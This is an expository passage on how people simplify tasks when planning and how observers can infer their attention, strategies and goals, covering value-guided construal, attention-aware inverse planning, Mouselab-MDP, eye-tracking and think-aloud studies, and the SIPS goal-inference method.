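A simplified model of a task can be enough to plan with. The planners in the previous section save effort by limiting their search, but most still search a complete description of the task. People can also simplify the description itself. A driver, for example, can leave out cars that will not affect her. If she leaves out a car that does affect her, looking further ahead does not help, because that car is missing from every step she imagines.

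*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) calls the simplified version of a task a *construal*. In its theory, *value-guided construal*, people include an object in the construal only if the improvement to their plan outweighs the effort of keeping the object in mind.

### Choosing what to include

The *value of representation*, or VOR, of a construal C is

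VOR(C) = V(π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the plan the person makes, which is the best plan for a world that contains only the objects in C. V(π_C) is the value of following that plan in the real world, with every object present. |C| is the number of objects in C, and one unit of reward is subtracted for each of them to account for the effort of thinking about it.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a driver who wants to overtake a slow car on a highway. A second car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the roadside. As an invented scoring, suppose that overtaking at once is worth 10 points, overtaking after waiting for a gap is worth 8, and a crash subtracts 100. Pulling out without checking the passing lane leads to a crash one time in five.

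| Cars in the construal | Resulting plan | Real value of the plan | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drive on into the slow car | −100 | −100 |
| Slow car | Pull out at once | −12 | −13 |
| Slow car, passing car | Wait for a gap | 8 | 6 |
| All three | Wait for a gap | 8 | 5 |

The other four combinations score below −13. The best construal contains the two moving cars, because adding the parked one lowers the score by a point without changing the drive.

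Ho and colleagues apply the Boltzmann-rational rule to construals instead of actions, so they do not assume that people always find the best construal. The probability of choosing C is proportional to exp(VOR(C)/α), where a larger α means more random choices. If α is 1, the driver considers only the two moving cars about 73 per cent of the time and all three about 27 per cent. She almost never overlooks the passing car. The predicted probability that she is aware of an object is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

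### Maze experiments

To test such predictions, Ho and colleagues asked people to move a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a fixed cross-shaped wall in the centre and, in the first experiment, seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. In the model, a person loses one point for every step. It is worth representing an obstacle on her route, since she might keep bumping into it if she ignored it, but not one in a corner she would never enter.

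In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People gave higher ratings to obstacles that the model predicted they would include. An increase of one standard deviation in the predicted probability of inclusion was associated with an increase of 0.13 in rated awareness.

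These ratings might reflect what people noticed while moving, so a second experiment hid the obstacles after the first step, which meant its 162 participants had to plan the route in advance. On half the trials, participants stopped after two steps and immediately answered the awareness questions. The relationship was only slightly weaker, at 0.11 on those trials and 0.12 on the full ones.

Another 156 people solved four mazes designed to separate an obstacle's relevance from its closeness to the best route. Each maze contained obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route. Half the participants gave awareness ratings. The others saw two possible locations after each maze, said which one had held an obstacle, and rated their confidence. The model predicted awareness, recall, and confidence. An increase of one standard deviation in its prediction was associated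 with nearly double the odds of correct recall.

Two control groups saw the same layouts without having to plan. One group watched for a red dot while the layout was on the screen, for as long as a matched participant had spent planning. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the path a matched participant had taken. The model still helped to predict the planners' answers after accounting for what the control groups remembered, so looking at the layout and moving through it do not fully explain the results. In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles were hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model predicted they would include in their mental representation, and looked at those obstacles for longer.

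Ho and colleagues also tested whether people instead search the whole maze and remember whichever obstacles their search runs into. They compared their model with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and several measures of distance, using a version of the model in which people can revise the construal as they plan different parts of the route. In the specially designed mazes and the mouse experiments, removing this model's predictions worsened the statistical fit more than removing any other predictor. In the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the path mattered more than the model's predictions. This was true even on trials that ended after two steps, so it was not just a result of passing close to the obstacle. The specially designed mazes are therefore better evidence for value-guided construal, because they separate an obstacle's relevance from its distance.

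None of this explains how people find a good construal, which could be harder than solving the maze. Ho and colleagues computed a full plan for each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles. They present this calculation as a standard for comparison and leave the mental procedure to future research.

### Keeping an old construal

People can save effort by reusing their construal from the last problem. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, propose that people avoid the effort of representing details and of switching from one kind of representation to another. An article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of thinking of a building as a single solid obstacle. This is usually sensible, since people seldom walk through other people's homes to get to work, but the habit can persist when a way through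 would be useful.

The experiments used mazes with notches in the obstacles that could serve as shortcuts. In two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both costs explained when people planned well or badly and how long they took.

When changing a mental model takes effort, a person's best choice depends on the model she already has. Suppose a passage through a shopping centre would save a pedestrian three minutes, and the effort of keeping it in mind is equivalent to one minute. If she already thinks of the centre as having passages, she gains two minutes by using this one. If she thinks of it as a solid block, and the effort of changing her view is equivalent to four minutes, she does better on this trip to walk around. An observer who ignored how she already thought of the centre might wrongly conclude that she dislikes shopping centres.

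### The effect of spatial attention

Visual attention makes some objects easier to include or leave out than others, a difference that counting objects does not capture. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses two of the maze datasets, adds a third collected in the laboratory, and reports that people's awareness of an obstacle depended on what was near it. In the first dataset, greater awareness of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours went with greater awareness of the obstacle itself, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29. For the two farthest obstacles, both coefficients were −0.13. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for each obstacle's relevance to the plan.

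A modified version of the model averages each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of its neighbours within three squares, as if a spotlight fell on the whole group. This raises the prediction for an irrelevant obstacle beside an important one. The modified model fitted the awareness ratings better in all three datasets. In the laboratory data, however, the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both the left and the right. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, the original model fitted better. People also solved these one-sided mazes faster and kept closer to the shortest route.

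People moved faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model. This was less expected, because departures should not help if the model described the most useful way to simplify a maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided layouts may partly explain the result. Nearly everyone also did well at the task, which left little variation to explain.

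These findings are compatible with a trade-off between effort and usefulness, but they are evidence against a penalty of one point per object. Including an object next to one that a person is already attending to may take little effort, and leaving it out may itself take effort. Some people also tended to concentrate on one side of the screen whether or not the relevant obstacles were there, and those who did this most in one kind of maze also did it most in the other. To predict what a particular person will overlook, an observer therefore needs to learn something about that person's attention.

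### Inferring attention from behaviour

Banerjee and colleagues add such personal tendencies to value-guided construal and then work backwards from behaviour to estimate them. They call the problem *attention-aware inverse planning*. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota, for example, may look out for ice by default, while a driver from southern California may tend to ignore it. In their model, the probability that a person in situation s chooses construal C is

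P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + Σ λ_i φ_i(s, C) )

Each φ_i measures a feature of the construal, such as the number of ice patches it includes, and λ_i is the person's bias towards that feature. A positive λ for ice makes her more likely to consider ice, and a negative one makes her more likely to ignore it.

In the overtaking example, including the passing car raises the VOR from −13 to 6, a difference of 19. A driver with a bias of −5 against cars in the passing lane would overlook the passing car less than once in a million attempts. With a bias of −19, she would overlook it half the time. A bias against noticing something important can therefore go undetected until it is large enough to outweigh the benefit of noticing. A bias towards the parked car never affects her driving, because she follows the same plan whether or not she considers that car.

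The observer sees her actions but not her construal, so he has to add up the possibilities:

P(behaviour | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) × Π π_C(a_t | s_t)

The sum runs over all construals, and s₁ is the situation at the start. The product runs over the steps t of the trip, and each term is the probability that someone planning with construal C would take the action she actually took.

Suppose the driver pulls out in front of the passing car, and a driver who had noticed the car would do so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The probability that she pulls out is about 0.01 with no bias and about 0.5 with a bias of −19, so this one event favours the bias by 50 to 1. If she had waited, the evidence would have favoured no bias by about 2 to 1. The observer multiplies the probabilities over many trips and picks the λ that makes the record most likely.

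Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world containing traffic cones, parked cars and ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but a car that drives onto it has a 40 per cent chance of slipping to the left or right. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for each kind of object. Every driver made five trips in each of 25 scenarios.

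The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was much less accurate for parked cars. Because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large, drivers usually took account of the ones that mattered whatever their bias, and their behaviour revealed little about that bias.

### A case where inferring rewards fails

An observer who did not model attention would have to explain the same behaviour in another way. If the driver with a bias of −19 pulls out half the time and waits half the time, the Boltzmann-rational rule implies that she values the two actions equally. Waiting is worth 8, so for a crash worth x to her,

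0.8 × 10 + 0.2x = 8

and x is 0. The observer concludes that she doesn't mind crashing. He has at least reproduced how often she pulls out, though with a badly wrong reward.

Banerjee and colleagues found a scenario in the grid world where changing the rewards did not reproduce the behaviour either. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 against noticing ice and 10 towards noticing cones. Two of the ice patches lay between cones, and the driver crossed each of them about equally often. They then fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumed that the driver knew about all the ice. They fixed the rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars at their true values, and fitted a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, the discount factor, and two kinds of random error, one from the Boltzmann-rational rule and one from choosing actions completely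 at random.

Even the best combination of these settings fitted poorly. The resulting driver behaved more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly crossed the first patch while avoiding the second. This is probably because the original driver overlooked the ice and expected to go straight across either patch, whereas the fitted driver always expected that it might slip. A slip would lead to a different place on each patch, and a bonus that is the same for both cannot cancel that difference.

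The researchers chose this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it doesn't indicate how often failures occur. A separate bonus for each patch might also have fitted these trips better. But an estimated tendency to overlook ice would help predict what the driver does on another icy road, whereas bonuses tied to particular squares would not.

### Simulated driving in real traffic scenes

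Real traffic contains too many objects to try every construal. A scene with 15 other vehicles has 32,768 possible sets of vehicles, and each would need its own plan. Banerjee and colleagues reduced the work by hiding some of the vehicles from an existing driving program, trained by reinforcement learning, rather than training new planners. They also considered only construals containing a single vehicle, which left 166 across ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They estimated the real value of each construal from 40 simulated runs.

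In one highway scene, the program drove almost normally when it could see only the vehicle ahead that it needed to pass. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its destination and crashed.

The researchers gave 215 simulated drivers different values for three biases. These concerned how far a vehicle lay from the driver's direction of travel, how much its heading differed from the driver's, and whether it was moving towards the driver. Each driver made eight nine-second trips in each of the ten scenes, for a total of 12 minutes of driving, from which the method reliably recovered all three biases. In a separate check with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving, accuracy did not improve much after about 12 minutes.

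This shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic scenes, but the test was favourable because the same model generated and interpreted the behaviour, so there was no misspecification. Real drivers may follow other rules of attention, and they have other biases. Every construal also contained exactly one vehicle, so the penalty for representing objects was constant and cancelled out. The test therefore did not examine the theory's central trade-off.

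Each simulated driver also kept one construal for the whole trip. While overtaking, a real driver may notice another car and brake, and Banerjee and colleagues list changing construals as future work. The maze research already includes a model of such changes, but using it for inference would require summing over possible sequences of construals as well as individual construals.

The observer knew the rewards in advance and estimated only the biases, which is the most important limitation for learning what people want. If he had to infer both, he could not tell from this alone whether a driver who pulls out half the time overlooked the passing car or is indifferent to crashing. Her behaviour elsewhere might help, since someone indifferent to crashing would also take risks with cars that are hard to overlook. Records of where she looked before pulling out would be more direct evidence.

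## Inferring planning strategies from clicks and eye movements

In *process tracing*, psychologists record clicks, eye movements or spoken thoughts to learn how a person reached a decision, because the decision alone is often consistent with several explanations.

Suppose two commuters can take the motorway, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 45 when jammed, or the back road, which has always taken 27. One looks up both journey times every morning and takes the quicker road. The other looks up only the motorway and takes it if it is clear. They make the same choice every day, so an observer cannot tell from their choices which of them checks both times. Then roadworks end and the back road takes only 18 minutes, so the first commuter switches to it. The second still takes the motorway whenever it is clear, and an observer who assumed she had compared both times would conclude that she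 likes the motorway.

According to *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, psychologists' models of one-step decisions sometimes contradicted each other yet fitted the same choices equally well. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that fitting models to choices is still the main way to study planning.

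### The Mouselab-MDP task

In Mouselab, an older tool, people choose between options such as apartments and click to reveal each one's rent, size or location. *Mouselab-MDP* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to Markov decision processes, where one choice leads to the next. The spider's web with hidden rewards, described in the discussion of planning depth, is an example.

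In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) mostly used a version in which the spider goes left, up or right from the centre, continues one step in the same direction, and then turns left or right. This gives six routes and twelve locations. Each location holds a gain or loss of up to $48, with the largest amounts at the ends of the routes. A click costs $1, and participants' real bonus depends on their final total. Each click again stands for one step of planning, so the order of the clicks shows how the plan develops.

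### The likelihood of a click sequence

Jain and colleagues illustrate the data with a participant who clicks two first-step locations in her first round and three end locations in her last. Suppose she finds −24, +24 and +48 in the last round, then stops and moves to the +48. One possible strategy is *goal-setting*, which here means clicking the end locations in random order until one shows +48. Another is *myopic*, clicking first-step locations until one shows a gain.

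People seldom follow a strategy perfectly, so the model gives every click some probability:

P(c | s, b) = exp( Σ w_k f_k(c, b) / τ ) / Σ exp( Σ w_k f_k(c′, b) / τ )

Here c is a click, s is the strategy and b is what the person has uncovered so far. Each f_k is one of 51 features of the click, such as how many steps ahead the uncovered location is, and w_k is that feature's weight in the strategy. A larger τ means more erratic clicking. The sum in the denominator covers every click still available and the option to stop. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to steps of thinking instead of actions.

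A simplified calculation gives every action a strategy recommends a score of 4 after division by τ, and every other action a score of 0. At the start, there are twelve possible clicks and the option to stop. Goal-setting recommends six of these thirteen options, the clicks on the ends, so each of those clicks has a probability of e⁴/(6e⁴ + 7), or 0.163.

| What she does | Goal-setting | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
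| Clicks an end, finds −24 | 0.163 | 0.0058 |
| Clicks another end, finds +24 | 0.195 | 0.0058 |
| Clicks a third end, finds +48 | 0.242 | 0.0058 |
| Stops | 0.858 | 0.0059 |
| Whole sequence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 880 million |

Her clicks favour goal-setting over myopic planning by almost six million to one. Her route alone would favour it by only about six to one, because a myopic planner takes each route about one time in six on average.

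### The strategy library

Jain and colleagues built their library by reading through one experiment's click sequences one at a time and adding a new strategy whenever none of the existing ones could explain a sequence. They ended with 79 strategies of 13 types, including breadth-first search, best-first search, random clicking, and not clicking at all.

Their model assumes that a person uses one strategy throughout each round. Between rounds, she keeps it with probability p and otherwise switches to one of the other 78 with equal probability. The method then finds the most probable sequence of strategies for the whole experiment. If p is 0.6, keeping a strategy is 117 times as likely as switching to any particular alternative. The method therefore treats one odd round as a switch and a return only if the clicks in that round favour the other strategy by more than 117², or about 13,700, to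 one, so a few careless clicks don't count as a change of strategy.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated participants who learned in five different ways. It identified the right strategy in 80 per cent of rounds and the right type of strategy in 92 per cent. It would probably be less accurate for real people, because every simulated participant used strategies from the library.

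Someone who always checks three ends and then stops, whatever she finds, would have produced the same record as the participant above. If the library lacks this strategy, the method will probably report goal-setting and wrongly predict that she would have kept looking after three bad results. The random-clicking strategy acts as a warning only when the clicks look disorderly. Some evidence suggests that the library works beyond the task it came from. In the original task, each real click was 3.8 times as likely under the best-fitting strategies as under random clicking, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 times in three other webs. But the best of 79 strategies should beat random clicking even if none is correct. The current software also requires symmetrical maps without loops, which rules out most road networks.

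### Changes with practice

In an experiment with 164 people, the group that received no feedback often began by uncovering very little or by checking only the first step. Over 30 rounds, many of them switched to checking the final steps first, which is close to optimal when the largest amounts are there. This group used the optimal strategy 31 per cent of the time. A second group was told after every click what the optimal click would have been, and used the optimal strategy 58 per cent of the time. A third group received feedback only on their moves, with a delay after poor ones, and used the optimal strategy 24 per cent of the time.

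People took many different paths to their final strategy, and 86 per cent of these paths were unique. The changes looked like jumps, since people were no more likely to switch to a similar strategy than to a very different one. An estimate of someone's planner based on her first few attempts may therefore soon be wrong.

Practice did not always lead to the best strategy. When large and small amounts were equally likely everywhere, the most common strategy scored 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the worst strategy in the library and 1 is the best.

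### Eye movements and response times

*Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024) used eye movements instead of clicks. Students saw eleven locations in a circle, joined by arrows, and each reward appeared only while they looked at it. The arrows and rewards changed every round, and students had 15 seconds to plan and move. The analysis covered 28 students and 2,585 rounds.

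Before their first move, students looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, and at each location five steps away only 0.26 times. They became gradually less likely to continue along a path as it got longer, which supports limited planning depth but not a fixed horizon. They were also a little more likely to abandon a path after a low reward. This tendency rose steadily as rewards fell, whereas in the pruning model of Huys and colleagues it is specific to large losses. Callaway and colleagues suggest that the unchanging losses in the earlier experiment may have let people form a habit of avoiding them.

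Students often looked at the same location again, but these repeat looks did not make the reward there count for more. They may have been retracing the arrows to find their way around, so an observer should not treat every glance as a new judgement of value. A click record would miss these repeat looks because amounts stay visible after a click.

The most important result for inferring values is that the students cared about later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, but had often not seen them. Judged by their choices alone, they gave future rewards only 57 per cent as much weight as immediate ones, which an observer might mistake for impatience. The figure rose to 94 per cent when Callaway and colleagues counted only the rewards that each student had looked at.

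Response times are easier to collect than eye movements but harder to interpret. The four-in-a-row model of van Opheusden and colleagues predicted them only loosely. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings that suggest two speeds of mental simulation, one with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps and the other with about 800. A five-second response could therefore include about six imagined steps at the slower speed or at least 25 at the faster one. People also plan while they receive a reward or rest between rounds, and the response time for their next decision doesn't include that planning.

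### The effect of measurement on planning

The most serious objection to the click method is that having to click may change how people plan. Callaway and colleagues call the method "heavy-handed" and think it probably produces strategies that people would not use in the real world. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of Mouselab with eye tracking that supports this concern. People who had to click gathered less information and, to some extent, gathered it in a different order.

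Jain and colleagues accept that the same probably happens in their task. One of their two replies is that many questions concern the direction of an effect, such as whether feedback makes people plan further ahead, and the direction may well be the same when looking is easier. This reply defends the findings on practice better than any estimate of how much people plan. If a $1 fee makes someone check three ends instead of six, we can't tell from the record how many they would consider when driving to work.

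They also reply that real planning often takes effort too. A traveller choosing between cities she has never visited has to imagine each one, and a click with a fee may resemble this more closely than a free glance does. This is plausible but needs testing, and Jain and colleagues propose comparing plans people make in their heads with plans they make by clicking.

Eye tracking is less intrusive but also relies on an artificial display. Callaway and colleagues reply that people often look things up while they plan, for example on maps, calendars and game boards. Their method suits those situations better than it suits planning from memory.

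### Thinking aloud

Psychologists can also ask people to say what they are thinking. Early research on problem solving relied on this method, but coding the transcripts took so long that most studies had only a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used language models to code the transcripts. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The models turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had tried.

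The human coders would have needed 816 hours to code the 4,947 usable transcripts at their pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that agreed best with them, took less than two hours and cost $74. Its graphs differed from the human coders' graphs more than the coders' graphs differed from each other, so individual graphs need to be interpreted with some caution.

The study also measured the effect of talking on performance. People who talked solved 49 per cent of problems, compared with 53 per cent for a silent group, a difference that could be due to chance. They took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for the silent group. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without greatly changing how they reasoned.

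Transcripts can show which options a person never considered. Players solved only 20 per cent of the problems that required division, and 47 per cent of those who failed such a problem never mentioned dividing. Some may have tried it silently, but many probably never thought of it.

Other recent work uses transcripts to study choices between gambles, which involve less planning. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* reports that, across 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices, language models given the transcripts predicted choices better than classic cognitive models did. This is a weak test of how people decide, because people talking through a choice may say what they are about to pick. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* reports that people's reasons depended more on the structure of the problem than on who was choosing. A planner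 fitted to a person in one kind of problem may therefore not describe that person in another.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write candidate models of 72 people, either from their choices alone or from their choices and think-aloud transcripts. Transcripts improved the fit for about 60 per cent of people and led to a different class of model for 69 per cent. For example, a model that directly compared the values of two gambles might be replaced by one that first combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. This suggests that choices alone were not enough to identify the mechanism, but it does not show that the new models were right. The ten choices used to measure fit also guided the search for models, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches based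 on the same choices would have produced different classes of model.

### Using process data to infer values

Suppose a player in the spider task uncovers +24 at one end, stops clicking and goes there, while a +48 lies hidden at another. The click record shows that she never saw the $48, so we can't infer from her choice how she compares the two amounts. An observer who assumed she knew every amount would wrongly conclude that she prefers $24 to $48, or hardly cares about money. In about a tenth of the later rounds in this web, people clicked on nothing, so we can infer almost nothing about what they want from their routes in those rounds.

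Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell why someone didn't look at a piece of information. Jain and colleagues could infer strategies because they had set the payoffs and knew what participants were trying to earn. A commuter who never checks the train times may have forgotten about the train, may dislike trains so much that the times don't matter, or may find checking too much effort. Felso uses clicks in Jain and colleagues' task to estimate how burdensome each person finds planning.

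Collecting process data takes money and effort. The eye-tracking study needed a laboratory, a chin rest and a separate calibration for each student, and it lost three of its 31 participants to poor calibration. In the Game of 24 study, about 19 per cent of recordings contained nothing relevant, and base pay for the 700 recruits, including the silent group, came to about $4,400, far more than the automated coding cost. Clicks are easy to record online, but only in a task that hides its information. None of these methods can be applied to existing records such as the 110 million trips in the Google Maps study, where researchers must infer the limits of people's planning from the routes they took.

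## Inferring goals from planners with limited search

An observer who has only the routes can still allow for limited planning by putting a limited planner inside Bayes' rule. The Boltzmann-rational rule goes straight from what a person wants to what she does. A bounded planner has a step in between. The person's goal leads her to a plan, which may be short or mistaken, and she acts on the plan. The observer can't see the plan, so he adds up all the plans she might have made:

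P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | plan) P(plan | goal)

He then multiplies the result by the prior probability of the goal, as in all inverse planning. A *goal* here is a simple kind of reward, which the person receives only on reaching a certain state.

### Why a failed plan can reveal its goal

Doors, Keys & Gems is a puzzle in which a player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block some paths, and each key opens only one door. In one example, a player picks up a key, ignores two others that she will need, and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. She has now used her only key and can't reach any gem.

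Someone watching would probably still conclude that she wanted the blue gem. A perfect planner would never have opened that door, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational rule must treat opening it as a random error, which is weak evidence for any particular gem. A planner who stops searching early might well open it if she wants the blue gem, because the other side is closer to that gem. If she would open it 30 per cent of the time when she wants the blue gem and 1 per cent of the time when she wants the red one, seeing her open it raises the odds of blue over red by a factor of 30.

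*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) turned this reasoning into a working method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

### The planner in SIPS

The planner looks for a route by examining possible future states one at a time, up to a random limit. The limit follows a negative binomial distribution, which counts the successes before the r-th failure in a series of trials. Here a success means carrying on with the search, and each trial succeeds with probability q. The usual settings were q = 0.95 and r = 2, which give an average limit of 38 states. The limit is below ten about 10 per cent of the time, and 100 or more about 4 per cent of the time.

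She prefers states that seem to lie on a short route to the goal. The probability that she examines state s next is proportional to

exp( −( c(s) + h(s) ) / γ )

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and γ sets how random the search is. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state that seems to lie on a route one step longer is about 22,000 times less likely to be next. Most of her mistakes therefore come from the rough estimate and the limit on search. In the gem puzzle, the estimate ignores locked doors, so a square just behind a door can look very promising.

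When she reaches her limit, she follows the plan to the last state she selected, even if it is far from the goal. She plans again, with a new random limit, when that plan runs out or when she ends up somewhere she did not expect.

### Following a person's plans as she acts

Exact inference would require a sum over every possible series of plans. SIPS instead uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited number of guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and the plan that the person might be following towards it. The method works as follows:

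1. Start with several particles for each goal. The main accuracy tests used ten.
2. Before each move, check whether each particle's plan already covers that move. If it doesn't, run the limited search to extend the plan.
3. Compare where each plan puts the person with where she actually is, and reduce the weight of the particles that are wrong. With the settings for the gem puzzle, a particle that is one square off loses about 3,000 times as much weight as one that is exactly right.
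4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, make copies of those and drop the others.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

With three gems there would be 30 particles. If six blue particles, three yellow and one red still match the player's moves equally well, the gems' probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

The method is fast because the observer only needs to plan when the person does, whereas a Boltzmann-rational observer has to solve the whole task for every goal before the first move. But the true goal can lose all its particles after a few surprising moves. SIPS has an optional remedy, *rejuvenation*, which proposes a goal near the person's current position, or a new plan starting from about the point where the old one went wrong, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule from Markov chain Monte Carlo. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed rejuvenation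 for failed plans and for plans with a lot of backtracking, but left it out of the accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

### Accuracy and speed

The researchers compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both of which assumed Boltzmann-rational choices. One calculated values for random states. The other was given in advance the states the person would visit, which is information no real observer could have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the moves, with the average computing time per move in brackets.

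| Task | SIPS | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, known states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, which has about 10³⁰ possible states, an attacker works through a set of servers. The first Boltzmann learner did no better than guessing in two of the tasks because its calculation had not converged. Its low scores show how hard it is to solve a large task completely, not that the Boltzmann-rational rule describes behaviour badly.

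The second Boltzmann learner is a fairer test of the rule. By this point it was more accurate than SIPS in every task, although SIPS had been more accurate in three of the four at the halfway point. SIPS also usually gave the true goal a higher probability. In Intrusion Detection, for example, that probability averaged 87 per cent at the three-quarter point, compared with 53 per cent for the second Boltzmann learner. The running times are only a rough guide, since the researchers ran the methods on different computers and in different programming languages.

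An older method, *plan recognition as planning*, was usually the most accurate. It assigns a lower probability to a goal the more the person's route exceeds the shortest route to that goal. It ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point in every Taxi, Block Words and Intrusion Detection problem, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS.

These results therefore support SIPS mainly as a good compromise between speed and accuracy. They hardly test its ability to interpret failure, because most of the tasks did not allow irreversible failures. The imperfect behaviour also came from the same planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, so the model was not misspecified.

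Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran further tests with mismatched planners. They also had five people solve gem and block puzzles with assigned goals. After three-quarters of each person's moves, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of the gem puzzles and 73 per cent of the block puzzles. This is encouraging, but the test did not cover failed plans, because the researchers recorded a person's moves only once that person had reached the goal.

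Giving SIPS the correct model of the planner did not always improve goal inference. In Block Words, some simulated players judged their progress only by counting the missing parts of the goal, which made their behaviour very erratic. SIPS identified their goals 37 per cent of the time when it assumed they used this count, and 43 per cent when it assumed they used a better estimate.

### Comparison with human judgements

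A small pilot study compared SIPS with people's guesses about a player's goal. The study had eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. Participants watched ten players in the gem puzzle, six of whom took poor routes or failed, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. The average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the probabilities from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from the Boltzmann learner that knew the states in advance.

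The difference was clearest when a player changed course. One player collected a key, headed towards the yellow gem and then turned back for a second key, which she needed to reach the blue gem. People and SIPS switched to blue as the likelier goal at about the time she turned back. The Boltzmann learner still favoured yellow, because it assumes random errors in the player's actions, and these can easily undo earlier moves. SIPS assumes the randomness is in the planning, so several steps back towards a key are strong evidence of a new plan.

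The methods also differed on the player who wasted her key. SIPS inferred that her goal was the blue gem when she turned towards the door, and this inference did not change after the failure. The Boltzmann learner gave the red gem the highest probability, and its probabilities stopped changing once no gem was within reach. Plan recognition as planning assigned equal probability to all three gems, although it had earlier ruled out the red one.

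The exact correlations are uncertain because there were so few participants, but the examples show a weakness in the Boltzmann-rational rule. Agreement with human judges suggests that people think of each other as planners who look only part of the way ahead, but it doesn't show that people actually plan this way.

### Slips and mistaken goals

A person can also fail with a good plan, by pressing the wrong button or by working carefully towards something that is not quite what she wanted. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends SIPS to these cases, with everyday examples such as locking oneself out of the house.

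In Block Words, a player might pick up an E when she meant to pick up the F beside it. If the observer's model doesn't allow for slips, a single wrong block can rule out the true word. If the model allows a slip on 2 per cent of moves, the wrong block makes the true word much less likely, but a few sensible moves afterwards can make it likely again. A player who thinks that "receive" is spelled "recieve" may plan efficiently and make each move deliberately, but still build the wrong tower. An observer who considers misspellings can still tell which word she had in mind.

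In experiments with two kinds of task, the extended model explained people's inferences about others' goals better than the alternative models did.

### Goals that are not on a list

SIPS chooses from a short list of goals, but people observing everyday behaviour seldom have such a list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from Block Words. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words, and 100 participants typed whatever words they thought the player might be spelling.

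The new model proposes words based on the letters already in place. If a player puts I on top of N and K, the model may propose "pink". It then simulates a limited search for each proposed word and checks whether the player's moves make sense for that word. If she next puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, since she would have to move the T again to get at the P. At its fitted setting, the model treats a move as about a seventh as likely as the best move if it leaves a route to the word that is two steps longer. The model also divides each word's weight by the probability of proposing it, so a word does not gain an advantage just because the model is likely to propose it.

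The researchers measured how much the model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that kept only two guesses at a time scored 0.35, an exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without checking the player's moves scored between 0.30 and 0.32. When the human participants were split into two halves, the overlap between the halves' guesses was 0.44. The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. When the first few letters were misleading, both tended to stick with words such as "atom" and "custom".

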